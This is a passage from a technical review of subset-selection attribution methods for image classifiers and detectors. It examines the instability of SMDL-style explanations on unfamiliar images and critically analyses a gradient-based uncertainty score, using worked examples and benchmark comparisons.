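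The pixel sets were smaller for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, on both CIFAR-10 and corrupted versions of it. Carter and colleagues expected the opposite, because the networks were less confident on the misclassified pictures and should have needed more pixels to reach the same threshold. A bird classifier is wrong whenever it labels a picture of a pepper, so small, odd-looking sets may be especially common for such out-of-distribution images. Once such a set has restored the score, adding the remaining regions changes it little, so their order means little.

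### More than one set can be enough

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, counted the separate explanations for each photograph. They divided 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches each and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept a VGG network's probability at or above 90 per cent of its value on the full image. They used beam search, which extends several partial sets at once. For 80 per cent of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough.

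Their figures for the number of explanations per photograph are hard to reconcile. With the widest search, they report an average of 1.87 sets that have no patch in common. But their breakdown gives one such set for 79 per cent of the photographs, two for 15 per cent, three for 2 per cent and four for 1 per cent, which implies an average of about 1.2. By the more cautious breakdown, 18 per cent of the photographs had at least two explanations with no shared patches, rising to 31 per cent if two sets may share one patch. Sets that share more patches did not count as different, so these figures understate how much choice a search has.

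In such cases, either set of regions is enough on its own. A method that returns a single ordering has to put one set first, and a trivial difference may decide which. Carter and colleagues saw something similar on CIFAR-10 when they replaced their backward search with a faster, gradient-based version. The selected pixels moved towards the image edges, although both versions found sets that gave the network a confidence of at least 0.99.

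Having several sufficient sets also leads to redundancy. Suppose the head alone and the water alone are each enough for "herring gull". The search needs only one of them to restore the prediction, so the second is superfluous by SMDL's consistency score. It is still necessary by the collaboration score, because the search must remove both to destroy the prediction. Some of the redundancy on unfamiliar images may therefore reflect real duplication in the evidence the network can use.

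People find it harder to predict a network's behaviour when they see only one of the sets. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a study in which participants predicted how a network would respond when part of an image was covered. Those who saw a graph of several explanations were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 57 per cent otherwise. Ordinary heat maps did not help significantly.

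Shitole and colleagues counted explanations on the ImageNet validation set, which resembles the training data, so their results show that the problem exists on familiar photographs but not whether it is more common on unfamiliar ones.

### Near-ties can change the whole selection

Greedy search picks the region with the highest objective, no matter how small its lead. The example below uses invented scores for a photograph of a heron with four regions: head, wing, reeds and water. The only change in the second run is that slight noise has raised the consistency score of the set containing only the reeds by 0.01. A dash marks a set that the search never evaluates.

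| Step | Set | Objective, first run | Objective, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | head | **0.660** | 0.660 |
| 1 | reeds | 0.655 | **0.665** |
| 1 | wing | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 1 | water | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 2 | head + wing | **0.950** | – |
| 2 | head + reeds | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | head + water | 0.840 | – |
| 2 | reeds + water | – | **0.940** |
| 2 | reeds + wing | – | 0.830 |

The first run selects the head and the wing, and the second selects the reeds and the water. The two explanations share no regions, yet their objective values differ by only 0.01. The wing is the best region to add to the head, and the water is the best to add to the reeds, so the first region selected determines the second.

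If a disturbance can move each candidate's objective by up to $\varepsilon$, the choice is certain to stay the same only when the best candidate leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. How far a disturbance moves the objective depends on the weight of the score it changes. In SMDL, a change of 0.01 in any score moves the objective by 0.01. In LIMA, a change of 0.01 moves the objective by 0.2 in the case of the consistency score and by 0.0005 in the case of the confidence score.

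Small chances of a change also add up over a complete ordering. A search over 25 regions makes 24 choices, because the last region is the only one left. If each choice had an independent 5 per cent chance of changing, the whole order would stay the same only 29 per cent of the time, or 9 per cent with 49 regions. Real choices are not independent, but the calculation shows why a finer partition can make the order less stable. The first few regions matter most to a reader, and their order depends on fewer choices.

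Carter and colleagues found an extreme case in ResNet20, where the pixels selected by their backward search clustered along the bottom border of the pictures. They suspected the fixed tie-breaking rule, so they added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the network's outputs during the search. The selected pixels then lay closer to the centre over 1,000 pictures. Exact ties are probably common in such a search because masking one pixel of a confidently classified picture barely changes the predicted probability. They should be rarer among 25 large regions, where near-ties are the more likely problem.

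Lower confidence could make near-ties between regions more frequent on unfamiliar images. Suppose one region leads another by 0.018 in target probability when the full image reaches 0.9. If the full image reaches only 0.4 and the lead shrinks in proportion, it becomes 0.008, and a disturbance of 0.01 can reverse it. This assumes that the disturbance does not shrink too. The argument also applies less directly to SMDL, whose consistency score compares feature vectors and does not use the probability. Chen and colleagues write in the LIMA paper that searching by changes in confidence alone is "often unstable", and that Shitole and colleagues' method works only when the network is highly confident. A greedy search already scores the best and second-best candidates at every step, so anyone running one could check whether the gap between them shrinks on unfamiliar images without extra model evaluations.

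### Some components depend on familiar images

Besides the network's response to the target, SMDL relies on a heat map, a feature distance and a confidence score. All three depend on networks trained on familiar photographs, and each could fail differently.

#### The heat map

HSIC-Attribution needs no training, but it computes its heat map from the network's outputs on masked copies of the photograph. If the network responds erratically, the map ranks the patches badly, and SMDL builds its regions from that ranking. On a 10 × 10 grid with 25 regions, suppose four patches cover the bird's head. If they rank 1st to 4th, they form one region, and the search can reveal the head in a single step. If they rank 1st, 9th, 17th and 33rd, they fall into four regions, each with three unrelated patches, and the search has to reveal 16 patches to show the whole head. This would produce the fragmented,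 redundant selections that Gupta and colleagues describe.

In subset selection itself, SMDL's insertion score varied with the attribution method that supplied the heat map. Across six methods, it ranged from 0.6920 to 0.7262 on familiar CUB photographs and from 0.4927 to 0.5752 on Celeb-A faces. The effect appears to be larger on unfamiliar images, since heat-map regions lost far more of their insertion score on CIFAR-100 pictures than superpixels did. Superpixels depend only on the image, so the network cannot distort them. However, Gupta and colleagues also list HSIC in the superpixel rows of their results without explaining its role there. The comparison may also involve different numbers of regions, so it does not completely isolate the heat map's effect.

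#### The feature distance

A network trained on birds learns features that distinguish one species from another, but it may have none that distinguish a pepper's stalk from a shadow. SMDL's effectiveness score can then register almost no difference between two regions with different content.

In the gull example from the second section, the search chose the head over the duplicate half of the water only because of this score. Without it, the duplicate led by 1.61 to 1.59. The score added twice the feature distance, which was 0.10 for the duplicate and 1.20 for the head.

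Now suppose the network's features no longer distinguish the head from the water, and the distance between them drops from 0.60 to 0.055. Effectiveness then adds only 0.11 to the head, and the duplicate scores higher, 1.71 to 1.70. Losing the contrast between duplicates and different content is enough to cause this, even if the score does not fail completely. If both distances shrank by the same factor, the head would still score higher until they fell below 2 per cent of their original size.

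Masking may distort these distances even on in-distribution images, because the network receives each region alone on a black background. If its features mainly reflect the shape and position of the visible patch, two regions of the same water can be far apart and two different objects can be close together.

A failure of the feature distance would weaken SMDL most on the Celeb-A faces, where it depends far more on effectiveness than on the birds. With effectiveness as the only score, SMDL reached an insertion AUC of 0.5615 on the faces, 98 per cent of the full objective's result. Chen and colleagues tested SMDL on the datasets for which they had trained or chosen the networks, so these tests do not show whether the distances lose contrast on unfamiliar images.

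#### The confidence score

SMDL's separate confidence network harms the selection order when its errors differ between candidates by more than the other scores do. If it were equally wrong about every masked version of a pepper image, the error would add the same amount to every candidate's score and leave the order unchanged. LIMA nearly removes the risk of harm by giving confidence a tiny weight.

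These three components cannot fully explain the problem, because VPS uses none of them and its insertion scores still fell steeply on unfamiliar images in the detector experiment. That fall must have another cause, such as the detector's lower scores, its response to masked images or a real change in what it relies on. VPS is also the only method here that fits Gupta and colleagues' criticism about missing diversity constraints.

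### Did the explanation change or did the network?

In the LIME and tie-breaking experiments, the network and the photographs stayed the same, so the instability belongs to the method.

By contrast, accuracy fell when Carter and colleagues moved selected pixels from one network to another. One ResNet18 classified its own 5 per cent pixel subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random training run, reached 25.8 per cent on the same pixels. The two networks relied on different evidence, so faithful explanations of them have to differ, even if their accuracy on full images is similar.

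Gupta and colleagues' altered CUB photographs mix the two causes, because noise in the photograph may change the outcome of a near-tie or destroy the detail that the network was using. To help tell these apart, researchers can take the regions selected on the clean photograph, reveal the same regions of the altered one, and compare the resulting target probability with that of the newly selected regions.

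Suppose the new regions give the altered photograph a probability of 0.52. If the old regions give 0.51, they still work almost as well, and the search has probably just switched between two sufficient sets. If they give 0.20, the network no longer gets the same evidence from them, so the explanation should have changed. The swap needs only a few extra runs of the network, but it relies on masked images, so the result should hold for more than one way of filling the masked areas before anyone attributes the instability to the network.

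It also helps to measure how much the explanation varies when the photograph stays the same, by repeating the search on the clean photograph with different fills and tie-breaking rules and counting how many of the first few regions change. If two of the first five usually change, a change of two on the altered photograph is not evidence that the distortion had any effect.

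## How is uncertainty computed from layer-wise gradients?

Gupta and colleagues keep three of SMDL's four scores and replace the fourth, confidence, with one based on gradients. A gradient here measures how strongly the network's output would respond to small changes in the numbers inside one of its layers. They assume that an uncertain network is more sensitive to such changes, so larger gradients indicate greater uncertainty.

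To score a masked image, the algorithm adds random noise to the network's weights several times and records the size of the gradient at every layer each time. It then compares the averages with those of the training photographs and gives masked images with unusual gradients lower confidence scores.

### Adding noise to the weights

Let $\theta_\ell$ be the weights of layer $\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ their standard deviation. In noisy pass $t$, the algorithm uses the weights

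$$\tilde\theta_\ell^{(t)}=\theta_\ell+\alpha\,\sigma_\ell\,r_\ell(x)\,\epsilon_\ell^{(t)},\qquad \epsilon_\ell^{(t)}\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall amount of noise. Multiplying by $\sigma_\ell$ keeps the noise in proportion to the layer, because noise that hardly affects a layer with widely spread weights could overwhelm one whose weights are all close together. The multiplier $r_\ell(x)$ depends on the image:

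$$r_\ell(x)=1+\beta\tanh\!\big(\gamma\,(\lVert\phi_\ell(x)-\bar\phi\rVert_2-\rho_0)\big)$$

Here $\phi_\ell(x)$ is the image's features at layer $\ell$. The centroid $\bar\phi$ is the average of the training photographs' feature vectors in the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier, and $\rho_0$ is the median distance of those vectors from the centroid. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the multiplier stays between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly it moves between them.

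With the invented values $\alpha=0.1$, $\sigma_\ell=0.05$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=0.2$ and $\rho_0=10$, the noise behaves as follows.

| Distance from the centroid | Multiplier | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 0.0074 |

In Gupta and colleagues' formula, the multiplier is 1 at the median distance from the centroid and lowest at the centroid, so half the training photographs get less than the standard amount of noise. They mistakenly write that the multiplier is about 1 near the centroid, but the error is harmless, since distant images still get more noise than close ones.

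A bigger problem is that the centroid averages the features of 200 species and need not resemble any of them. If gulls lie far from it in one direction and ducks lie far from it in the opposite direction, a pepper whose features fall between the two can be closer to the centroid than any bird is. The algorithm would then add the least noise to the pepper image, even though it is the least familiar.

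The formula also compares the features of every layer with a centroid from the penultimate layer. In ResNet-101, the network that Chen and colleagues used for the bird photographs, the penultimate layer has 2,048 numbers and the first layer about 800,000, so the centroid cannot be subtracted from the first layer's features. An implementation could use the penultimate features throughout, which would give every layer the same multiplier, or it could compute a centroid and a median distance for each layer. Gupta and colleagues say that for altered photographs the extra noise goes mainly to the early layers. This requires the second option, but their algorithm computes only one centroid.

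As written, the formula has one random number per layer, which would shift all of that layer's weights by the same amount. It was probably meant to have a separate number for each weight. It is also unclear how the algorithm can run a whole batch of images through one set of noisy weights when each image has its own multiplier. Either each image needs its own copy of the network or the batch has to share a multiplier.

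The noise is meant to imitate epistemic uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues took inspiration from Deep Ensembles, which trains several networks, and SWAG, which estimates a spread of plausible weights from the later stages of training. In both cases the variation comes from training. Random noise perturbs all the weights in a layer alike, including those that the training data determine precisely, so a noisy copy may just be a worse bird classifier. How much worse depends on $\alpha$, but Gupta and colleagues do not report the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ or the number of passes.

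### From gradients to a descriptor

In each noisy pass, the algorithm takes the gradient of the output $\hat y$ with respect to the activations $a_k$ of layer $k$, the numbers that the layer produces for this image. It keeps only the gradient's length:

$$\eta_k^{(t)}=\lVert\nabla_{a_k}\hat y^{(t)}\rVert_2$$

Averaging over the $T$ passes gives the gradient descriptor, a list with one number for each of the $K$ layers:

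$$d=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\eta_1^{(t)},\dots,\eta_K^{(t)}\big)$$

A bird classifier outputs 200 numbers, and Gupta and colleagues do not specify which number, or which combination of them, $\hat y$ is. If $\hat y$ is the raw score of one species, before the softmax, its gradient in the penultimate layer is that species' weight vector in the classifier, which is the same for every image apart from the added noise. This entry of the descriptor would then hold almost no information about the image.

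If $\hat y$ is instead the species' probability $p$, and the other species share the rest equally, the length of the gradient in that layer is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.048 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.25 at 0.5, so the less certain prediction has the longer gradient, as the premise suggests. But when all 200 species are equally likely, the product is only 0.005, and the gradient is about a tenth as long as for the confident prediction. Longer gradients therefore indicate greater uncertainty only while the probability stays above one half.

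Gupta and colleagues also write that their method penalises regions whose gradients fluctuate strongly from one noisy pass to the next. But the formula only averages the gradients' lengths, so lengths of 0.4 and 2.4 give the same result as two lengths of 1.4. Changes in the gradient's direction can raise the average length, so the descriptor captures some instability, but the standard deviation across the passes would measure it directly without extra runs.

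The average is also random. If the gradient length at one layer varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of ten passes has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A second run of the search could choose differently between candidates with nearly equal scores, which is a drawback for a method meant to make explanations more stable. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but it still depends on the seed. Using the same noise for all candidates in a step would probably cancel part of the error.

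### The distance from the training photographs

The algorithm next measures how unusual the descriptor is, using the Mahalanobis distance. This distance takes into account how much each number normally varies and which numbers tend to vary together:

$$s=\sqrt{(d-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(d-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training photographs' descriptors, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the small constant $\lambda$ ensures that the matrix has an inverse.

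Take a network with two layers whose training descriptors have a mean of (1.0, 2.0), variances of 0.04 and 0.25, and no correlation. For a masked image with the descriptor (1.4, 2.5), and with $\lambda=0$, the distance is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2}{0.04}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.25}}=\sqrt{4+1}=2.24$$

The first layer deviates less than the second but contributes four times as much to the sum, because its gradients vary less across the training photographs.

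Correlation between the two layers' gradients can change the distance considerably. Without it, the descriptors (1.4, 2.5) and (1.4, 1.5) are both 2.24 from the mean. If the gradients usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, the distance for (1.4, 2.5) is still 2.24, but for (1.4, 1.5) it grows to 4.77 because one layer is above its average and the other below. Setting the constant $\lambda$ to 1 in the uncorrelated case would reduce the distance from 2.24 to 0.60, and Gupta and colleagues do not give a value for $\lambda$ either.

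The distance treats deviations in both directions alike. The descriptor (0.6, 1.5), with gradients well below average, is also 2.24 from the mean, so its image gets the same uncertainty score as the one with large gradients. This contradicts the premise that larger gradients mean lower confidence, but it means the distance can still detect unfamiliar images if their gradients are smaller than those of familiar ones.

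The training descriptors may also not suit masked images. Gupta and colleagues do not mention masking the training photographs, but the images scored early in the search are mostly black. If the descriptors come from complete photographs, almost every early candidate may be far from the mean, and differences between candidates may depend more on the shape of the mask than on the regions it leaves visible. One could avoid this by computing the descriptors from training photographs masked to leave the same number of regions visible as in the candidates.

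### A score that depends on its batch

The last step rescales the distances within a batch of images, so that the smallest, $s_{\min}$, becomes 0 and the largest, $s_{\max}$, becomes 1. It then subtracts the result from 1:

$$u=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}},\qquad s_{\text{conf}}=1-u$$

In a batch with distances of 1, 2.24 and 4, the masked image from the example has an uncertainty of 1.24/3 = 0.41 and a confidence of 0.59. If the largest distance is 10 instead of 4, its uncertainty falls to 1.24/9 = 0.14 and its confidence rises to 0.86, even though the image, the network and the image's own distance are unchanged.

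This can change which region the search selects. Suppose the three images show the water, the gull's head and the gull's body, and the distances are 1 for the water and 2.24 for the head. Each total below is the confidence score plus invented values for the other three scores.

| Candidate | Other three scores | Confidence, body at 4 | Total | Confidence, body at 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
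| Water | 1.50 | 1.00 | **2.50** | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Head | 1.70 | 0.59 | 2.29 | 0.86 | **2.56** |
| Body | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The search selects the water in the first case and the head in the second, even though only the distance of the body has changed and the body would not be selected in either case.

The confidence score of a subset therefore depends on which other images are scored with it. The set containing only the head, for example, has no score until those images are chosen. The greedy guarantee does not apply even in principle, because monotonicity and submodularity are properties of functions that assign each set a single value.

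Gupta and colleagues do not state which images form a batch. If each batch contains all the candidates of one step, the search compares them on a common scale, but scores from different steps are not comparable. If memory limits force the user to split the candidates into several batches, scores within a step are not comparable either, because each batch is scaled separately from 0 to 1.

The rescaling also magnifies trivial differences. Distances of 2.24, 2.25 and 2.26 become confidence scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. In the first step of the gull run in the second section, the consistency scores ranged only from 0.30 to 0.56, so a confidence score that always spans 0 to 1 could easily determine the choice if all the scores had equal weight. Whenever two candidates remain, one gets 1 and the other 0. When only one remains, the formula divides zero by zero, so the implementation needs a special rule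 for the last step of every complete ordering.

If the batch contains only masked versions of one photograph, the score also no longer reflects whether the photograph is unfamiliar. All the fragments of a pepper may be far from the training descriptors, but the closest one still gets a confidence of 1. A fixed conversion such as $e^{-s/c}$, with the constant $c$ set once from the training data, would preserve the distance from the training data and give each descriptor the same value in every batch.

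### Training data and computing cost

Gupta and colleagues' method, which they describe as lightweight and needing no additional training, does not require training a second network. But the algorithm uses the centroid, the median distance, and the mean and covariance of the descriptors, all computed from training photographs. Someone who has downloaded a network without its training data cannot compute them.

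When no training descriptors are available, the algorithm uses each descriptor's Euclidean distance from its batch average. The score then measures how much a candidate differs from the other candidates. If one region shows the gull's head and all the others show sky, the head may well have the most unusual gradients and get the lowest confidence. This version still needs the centroid and the median distance to set the noise.

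The number of network runs grows quickly. Ranking 25 regions requires scoring 325 subsets, each with $T$ noisy passes. The table assumes $T=10$, and each pass includes a forward run and a backward run to obtain the gradients.

| Regions | Subsets scored | Noisy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 325 | 3,250 |
| 49 | 1,225 | 12,250 |
| 98 | 4,851 | 48,510 |

The other scores need 650 forward runs for 25 regions. One of these runs per subset can also supply the features for the noise multiplier. If a backward run takes about as much computation as a forward run, the total is equivalent to 7,150 forward runs, about seven times the 975 needed for the original SMDL. The difference in running time could be larger if each candidate has its own noise multiplier, because graphics processors are fastest when many images go through the same weights at once.

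The training descriptors need to be computed only once. CUB has about 6,000 training photographs, so ten passes for each would take about as much computation as explaining 18 new photographs. A user who wants only the first five regions can stop after 115 subsets, or 1,150 noisy passes. Gupta and colleagues report no running times, but they name the trade-off between faithfulness and computation as an open problem.

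### Are large gradients a sign of uncertainty?

The idea of using gradient sizes from several layers comes from *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020). During training, gradients determine how much the weights change in response to an example. Lee and AlRegib argue that a familiar image should need only a small change, because the network already has the features to represent it, whereas an unfamiliar image would require new ones.

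Computing a training gradient requires a label, which a new image does not have. Lee and AlRegib therefore used a deliberately wrong label that marked every class as correct. They measured the squared length of the gradient for each set of weights and passed these values to a small detector network, which had to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They measured the detector's success by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random familiar image and a random unfamiliar one in the right order (0.5 is chance).

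For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the detector scored 0.998 on photographs of house numbers, against 0.971 for the best competing method, which used Mahalanobis distances between features. On TinyImageNet, a set of small everyday pictures, it scored 0.932 and the Mahalanobis method 0.997. Lee and AlRegib also tested corrupted images. Their detector recognised even slight noise in CIFAR-10 pictures almost perfectly, but scored 0.502, about chance level, for slight noise in photographs of traffic signs.

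They trained the detector on examples from the same unfamiliar datasets they tested it on. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, criticise this because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images a deployed network will receive. Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing descriptors with training data only.

Huang and colleagues also found the opposite relationship, with larger gradients for familiar images. Their method, GradNorm, measures how far the prediction is from giving every class the same probability, and takes the gradient of that measure with respect to the last layer's weights. When they used the predicted class as the label instead, familiar images had smaller gradients.

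A short calculation explains the reversal. With the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k-t_k$, the predicted probability minus the probability in the label. The table gives the sum of the absolute values over 200 species, assuming all species except the predicted one share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of the predicted species | Label: all species equal | Label: predicted species |
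|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.79 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 1.40 |

A confident prediction is far from the uniform label and close to its own label, so its gradient is large with the uniform label and small with its own. Whether a large gradient indicates familiarity or uncertainty therefore depends on the quantity one differentiates, which Gupta and colleagues do not specify. They cite work that takes each approach, including *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021), which uses the network's own prediction in place of the missing label. Their two-sided distance means they do not have to choose a direction, but differentiating a different output would still change the descriptors and the selections.

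Huang and colleagues also found that adding gradients from earlier layers made detection of new kinds of object worse. With ImageNet as the familiar data, they set the detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepted. It accepted 55 per cent using gradients from the last layer, 69 per cent using gradients from all the weights together, and 74 per cent using gradients from the first block of layers. Huang and colleagues did not study altered photographs of familiar classes, where early layers may be more useful.

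*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) disputes that OOD detection needs gradients. Huang and colleagues had shown that the GradNorm score is the size of the features in the penultimate layer multiplied by the distance between the prediction and equal probabilities. An ordinary forward pass gives both, so Igoe and colleagues compared gradient scores with scores that use only quantities from the forward pass.

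| Score | AUROC, small datasets | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the prediction from equal probabilities | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Feature size × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

Energy is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores. On the small datasets, the best gradient score reached 0.926, which is close to 0.935 given how widely the results varied between pairs of datasets. On ImageNet, GradNorm did better than the score based on the prediction alone but worse than the product of feature size and energy. Gradients seem to contain useful information, but in these tests scores that take less computation did as well or better.

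Igoe and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation that unfamiliar images require new features. They designed a score that measures how hard it is to learn the new image while still classifying familiar ones correctly. If new features were the reason, gradients from the whole network should work better than those from the last layer, but the whole network reached 0.787 and the last layer alone 0.925. This is evidence against the explanation, although other ways of combining the layers might still work.

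None of these studies added noise to the weights or measured gradients with respect to activations, so they do not refute the method of Gupta and colleagues. They also address detection, which requires separating peppers from birds, whereas the search has to rank masked versions of the same pepper. A score that is excellent for detection can still be useless for the search, for example if it gives all the masked peppers nearly the same value.

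### What the distance assumes

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis distance as a way of detecting unfamiliar images. The method measures the distance from an image's features, rather than its gradients, to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. The theoretical reason is that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the resulting class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier.

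This argument does not apply to gradient descriptors. Gupta and colleagues also use one mean for all species, so a descriptor typical of a rare or difficult species may be far from that mean. Gradient lengths cannot be negative, and if most training photographs get confident predictions, the lengths may cluster near zero with a long tail above. A mean and a covariance matrix describe such a skewed distribution poorly.

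Lee and colleagues found that combining layers improved detection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the last layer's features alone detected 55 per cent of the unfamiliar images while accepting 95 per cent of the familiar ones, and combining the layers raised detection to 91 per cent. They learned a weight for each layer from validation examples, so unhelpful layers could get a weight near zero. In Gupta and colleagues' distance, however, the weights depend only on how the gradients vary among training photographs, so a layer whose gradients are unrelated to familiarity still adds to the distance.

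The original method also works much better on some networks than on others. Huang and colleagues measured an error rate of 82 per cent for it on ImageNet, compared with 55 per cent for GradNorm. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced much of the variation to the length of the feature vectors, which varied far more than a shared Gaussian distribution would allow. In the affected networks, images with short feature vectors looked in-distribution regardless of their content. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance cut the average error rate over 44 networks from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent.

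Black or single-colour images tend to produce weak activations and short feature vectors, so the unscaled distance often failed to detect them. Of 17 simple artificial image types, three networks failed on 5, 10 and 14 without scaling, and on none with it.

This matters for subset selection because the first masked images in a search are almost entirely black. Gupta and colleagues set the noise from unscaled feature distances, so these images could get less noise than a complete bird photograph. Their final distance uses gradient lengths, and nobody has tested whether black images cause the same problem with this distance. Scaling the descriptors to length 1 would not be an obvious remedy, because it would remove the overall size of the gradients and keep only their proportions across layers. After scaling, the descriptor (1.4, 2.5) from the worked example would look ordinary, because it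 has almost the same proportions as the training mean of (1.0, 2.0).

### Compared with the scores it replaces

The gradient score measures the uncertainty of the network being explained, unlike the evidential score that Chen and colleagues used in SMDL. LIMA's earlier entropy score also measures that network's uncertainty.

| | SMDL: evidential | LIMA: entropy | Gupta and colleagues: gradients |
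|---|---|---|---|
| Network it measures | A separately trained one | The one under explanation | The one under explanation |
| Use of training photographs | To train the second network | None | To compute averages and covariances |
| Extra runs per subset | 1 | None | 20 at $T=10$ |
| Same value in every batch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Depends on the target class | No | No | Only if $\hat y$ is the target's output |

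The evidential score also has an absolute meaning. If every fragment of a pepper provides little evidence for any bird, all of them can score 0.1, and the confidence score then hardly affects the order of the regions. The gradient score is rescaled across the batch, so it would range from 0 to 1 for the same fragments and affect the order as much as it does for a familiar gull.

Gupta and colleagues avoid the softmax because it can assign high confidence to unfamiliar images. The results on ImageNet partly support this choice, because scores based on the prediction alone did worse than GradNorm. But the entropy score needs no noise, gradients or training data, so it is the natural baseline for judging whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Gupta and colleagues compare the gradient score only with SMDL's evidential score and, for detectors, with VPS, which has no confidence score.

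## Does uncertainty guidance improve the explanations?

For the bird classifier, the gradient-based confidence score raised insertion in every comparison that Gupta and colleagues report, mostly by a small amount, and hardly changed deletion. For the object detector, it also raised insertion every time, but in six of eight comparisons it worsened deletion by at least as much as it raised insertion.

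### Results on the bird photographs

"SMDL" in the table means the objective with its original confidence score, and "new" means the same objective with the gradient-based one.

| Photographs | Partition | Insertion, SMDL | Insertion, new | Deletion, SMDL | Deletion, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | SEEDS | 0.6656 | 0.6991 | 0.0241 | 0.0290 |
| CUB | SLICO | 0.7251 | 0.7374 | 0.0272 | 0.0266 |
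| NABirds | SEEDS | 0.4495 | 0.5110 | 0.0159 | 0.0153 |
| NABirds | SLICO | 0.5232 | 0.5558 | 0.0170 | 0.0163 |
| CIFAR-100 | SEEDS | 0.3223 | 0.3549 | 0.0297 | 0.0286 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLICO | 0.3109 | 0.3493 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| Altered CUB | SEEDS | 0.3203 | 0.3312 | 0.0167 | 0.0166 |
| Altered CUB | SLICO | 0.3682 | 0.3801 | 0.0176 | 0.0173 |

Insertion rises by 2 to 5 per cent on CUB, 6 to 14 per cent on NABirds, 10 to 12 per cent on CIFAR-100 and about 3 per cent on the altered photographs. These gains are easier to interpret than the drops between datasets. If both methods explained the same network on the same photographs, the network's low confidence on unfamiliar images affected both equally and cannot account for the gains.

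Gupta and colleagues write that their method reduces or maintains deletion throughout, but there is one exception: on CUB with SEEDS, deletion worsens by 20 per cent, from 0.0241 to 0.0290. The absolute increase is only 0.0049, while insertion improves by 0.0335.

The small gain on altered photographs is more surprising, because the adaptive noise is supposed to help most with corrupted images. Gupta and colleagues expect such images to produce unusual gradients in the early layers, which the noise should amplify. They describe how the uncertainty score should respond to each type of shift but report no measured uncertainty values, so we cannot tell whether the score failed to respond to the corruption or responded without helping the search.

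### How much of the gap remains?

Gupta and colleagues say the method "significantly closes" the robustness gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. In the table, that gap is the insertion score on CUB minus the score on the unfamiliar set.

| Unfamiliar set | Partition | Gap, SMDL | Gap, new | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | SEEDS | 0.216 | 0.188 | 87% |
| NABirds | SLICO | 0.202 | 0.182 | 90% |
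| CIFAR-100 | SEEDS | 0.343 | 0.344 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLICO | 0.414 | 0.388 | 94% |
| Altered CUB | SEEDS | 0.345 | 0.368 | 107% |
| Altered CUB | SLICO | 0.357 | 0.357 | 100% |

The gap shrinks clearly in three of the six cases, by 6 to 13 per cent. This calculation is somewhat harsh on the method, since an improvement on CUB widens the gap. If we keep SMDL's CUB score as the fixed target, most of the gap still remains, with 72 to 84 per cent left on NABirds, 91 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 97 per cent on the altered photographs.

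The choice of partition usually matters more than the new confidence score. On CIFAR-100, switching from the heat-map grid to SEEDS raises SMDL's insertion by 0.1924, from 0.1299 to 0.3223, and the new score then adds 0.0326, about a sixth as much. On the altered photographs, switching from the grid to SLICO adds 0.2070, and the new score adds another 0.0119. The new score adds more than the change of partition in only two cases, both with SEEDS. On NABirds, the score adds 0.0615 and the switch to SEEDS adds 0.0392. On CUB, the score adds 0.0335, while the switch lowers insertion by 0.0176.

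On CUB, NABirds and altered CUB, someone using SMDL with SEEDS would do better to keep the old confidence score and switch to SLICO than to adopt the new score. Switching to SLICO requires no gradients or training data. Gupta and colleagues do not report the new score on the heat-map grid, where SMDL's explanations deteriorated most.

The gains on CUB are also smaller than the unexplained differences between papers. For SMDL on the heat-map grid, Gupta and colleagues got an insertion score 0.043 lower than Chen and colleagues in the original paper, and a deletion score about half as high. For LIMA with SLICO, Chen and colleagues reported a higher insertion score than the new method's (0.7748 against 0.7374), but a deletion score twice as high. The set-ups differ too much to rank LIMA against the new method from the published scores. LIMA came out eight months earlier, so running it on the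 same photographs would have been a natural comparison.

### Results for the object detector

For Grounding DINO, the new confidence score is used alongside VPS's existing clue and collaboration scores. Of insertion and deletion, one now improves while the other worsens, so the table also gives insertion minus deletion.

| Photographs | Partition | Insertion, VPS | Insertion, new | Deletion, VPS | Deletion, new | Difference, VPS | Difference, new |
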